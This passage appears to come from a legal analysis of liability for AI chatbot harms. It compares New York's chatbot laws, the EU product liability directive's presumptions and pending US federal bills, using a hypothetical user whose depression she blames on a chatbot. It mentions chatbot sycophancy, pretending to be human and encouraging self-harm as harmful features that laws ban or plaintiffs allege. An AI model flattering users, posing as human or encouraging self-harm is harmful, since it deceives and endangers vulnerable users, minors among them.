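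New York doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt, because the violation is operating without the protocol. If a company ran a chatbot without one for 100 days, the penalties could reach $1.5 million even if no user was hurt. A private plaintiff suing under California's SB 243 would recover nothing on those facts, because nobody was injured. New York's approach avoids the hardest question in these cases, which is whether the chatbot caused the injury, but the penalties don't compensate families.

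Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on October 28, 2026, which bans a dozen kinds of unsafe chatbot features for users under 18 starting January 1. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the banned features include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), and the law's definition isn't limited to products sold as companions.

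An injured New Yorker can still sue for negligence and cite a breach of either law as evidence of carelessness. She would have to prove causation much as Leah would in California.

### The European Union's presumptions

Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so no court has yet applied it to a chatbot. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

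The directive settles two points that American courts still dispute. Software is a product "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage", even when people use it over the internet, so calling ChatGPT a service would not exempt it from these rules. Compensable injury also includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a diagnosed psychosis or depression counts even without physical harm, though loneliness alone would not.

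The directive's preamble still excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a harmful reply is like that column, just as it could cite the mushroom guide in American law. A claim about memory or training is safer for the plaintiff because it concerns how the software works.

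The injured person must ordinarily prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps her in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- **Safety rules and malfunctions.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
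- **Typical harm.** Once she has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect".
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes what she could not fully prove.

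The company can rebut every presumption. The preamble gives two examples of a complex causal link that suit chatbot cases: the link between a drug and a health condition, and a link that requires explaining "the inner workings of an AI system".

Suppose Leah lives in Germany and uses a chatbot released in January 2027. After six months she has severe depression, which she blames on the chatbot's sycophancy and memory features. Her chat log and a psychiatrist's report would probably make her claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure. The typical-harm presumption would be much harder to use, because the controlled trials have not shown that these features typically cause depression. She would instead have to show that proving causation was excessively difficult and that the causal link was likely.

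| Question in Leah's case | California | The directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Disputed | Yes |
| Can she get internal records? | Yes, through broad discovery | Yes, after showing a plausible claim |
| Does depression alone count as an injury? | Doubtful for product claims | Yes, if medically recognized |
| Who must prove causation? | Leah | Leah, unless a presumption applies |
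| How strong must her proof be? | More likely than not | National standard, or "likely" if proof is excessively difficult |

How much the presumptions help a claimant depends on the standard of proof they replace. A German judge must ordinarily be convinced that a fact is true, while a Californian jury need only find it more likely than not. Suppose the evidence shows a 60 percent chance that a safer chatbot would have kept Leah well. She should win on causation in California. In Germany she would probably lose without the presumption, but with it, the company would have to rebut the causal link because the link is likely.

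At 40 percent, she would lose in California. The directive doesn't define "likely", and if European courts read it to mean more than 50 percent, she would lose there too. For a case like hers, the presumption may mainly give European plaintiffs nearly the same starting position as American ones. Its larger advantage is that a company loses if it cannot rebut the presumption, even if the evidence leaves the judge unsure.

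The directive leaves other parts of the dispute to national law, including how courts define a cause and how much they award. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the harm. The date the new rules take effect matters when an injury develops slowly. If Leah had begun talking to an older model in October 2026 and moved to a new one in January, the old rules would govern the first model and the new rules the second, so she might have to separate the harm each one did.

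### Three federal proposals

Congress could change these rules nationwide, but none of the main proposals has become law as of December 2026. In late October, Levy (2026) described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI" in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal attorney general sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. The classification would end the dispute between Judge Kuhl's approach and Judge Conway's, but plaintiffs would still have to prove that the defect caused the harm. Supporters can argue that an injured person's rights shouldn't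 depend on whether her state calls software a product. Opponents worry that the threat of lawsuits would discourage useful systems, as McGinnis does about strict liability generally. Companies could still raise a First Amendment defense.

A shorter bill that Hawley introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal in 2023 would have removed Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote that December, and it expired with that Congress. Other bills would repeal Section 230 altogether. An exclusion for AI would spare plaintiffs a long dispute over who provided a chatbot's words. But the 2023 wording was too broad because it covered any claim over conduct that involved "the use or provision" of generative AI. A website might have lost its immunity for a user's libelous post just because the site's AI tool had corrected the spelling.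 The current statute already suggests that companies are not immune for replies their own models write, so a narrower bill would mainly add certainty.

The third proposal, a framework the White House published on March 20, 2026, would help companies. It asks Congress to replace many state AI laws with one national standard. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran, 2026) reports that under this standard, a state could not hold a developer liable for "third parties' unlawful use" of its models. The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

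Such a rule would matter most when a user attacks someone else. The families of the Florida State University shooting victims allege that the gunman used ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI would surely invoke the rule against them. The rule applies less clearly to the killing of Suzanne Adams, because her son's conversations with ChatGPT may have been lawful even though the killing was not. It should not affect *Raine*, because Adam Raine was himself the injured person and suicide is not a crime in California.

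The main argument for the rule is that the criminal is the main wrongdoer, and Tran notes that companies are generally not liable for what others do with products they lawfully sell. Developers would also follow a single standard instead of a different rule in every state. But the rule could protect a company that knew about a particular danger, as the Tumbler Ridge families say OpenAI did. That protection would go well beyond the ordinary law of intervening acts.

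Tran expects narrow duties like SB 243's crisis protocol to survive, especially since the framework would let states keep enforcing child protection laws. She thinks developers could more easily challenge duties to monitor users continually or to adapt safeguards as users' behavior changes, by arguing that the state is really penalizing developers for what users do. Those are the duties that could catch a gradual decline. If states avoided them for fear of federal law, plaintiffs like Leah would have to rely on rules that begin to protect a user only once she mentions suicide.
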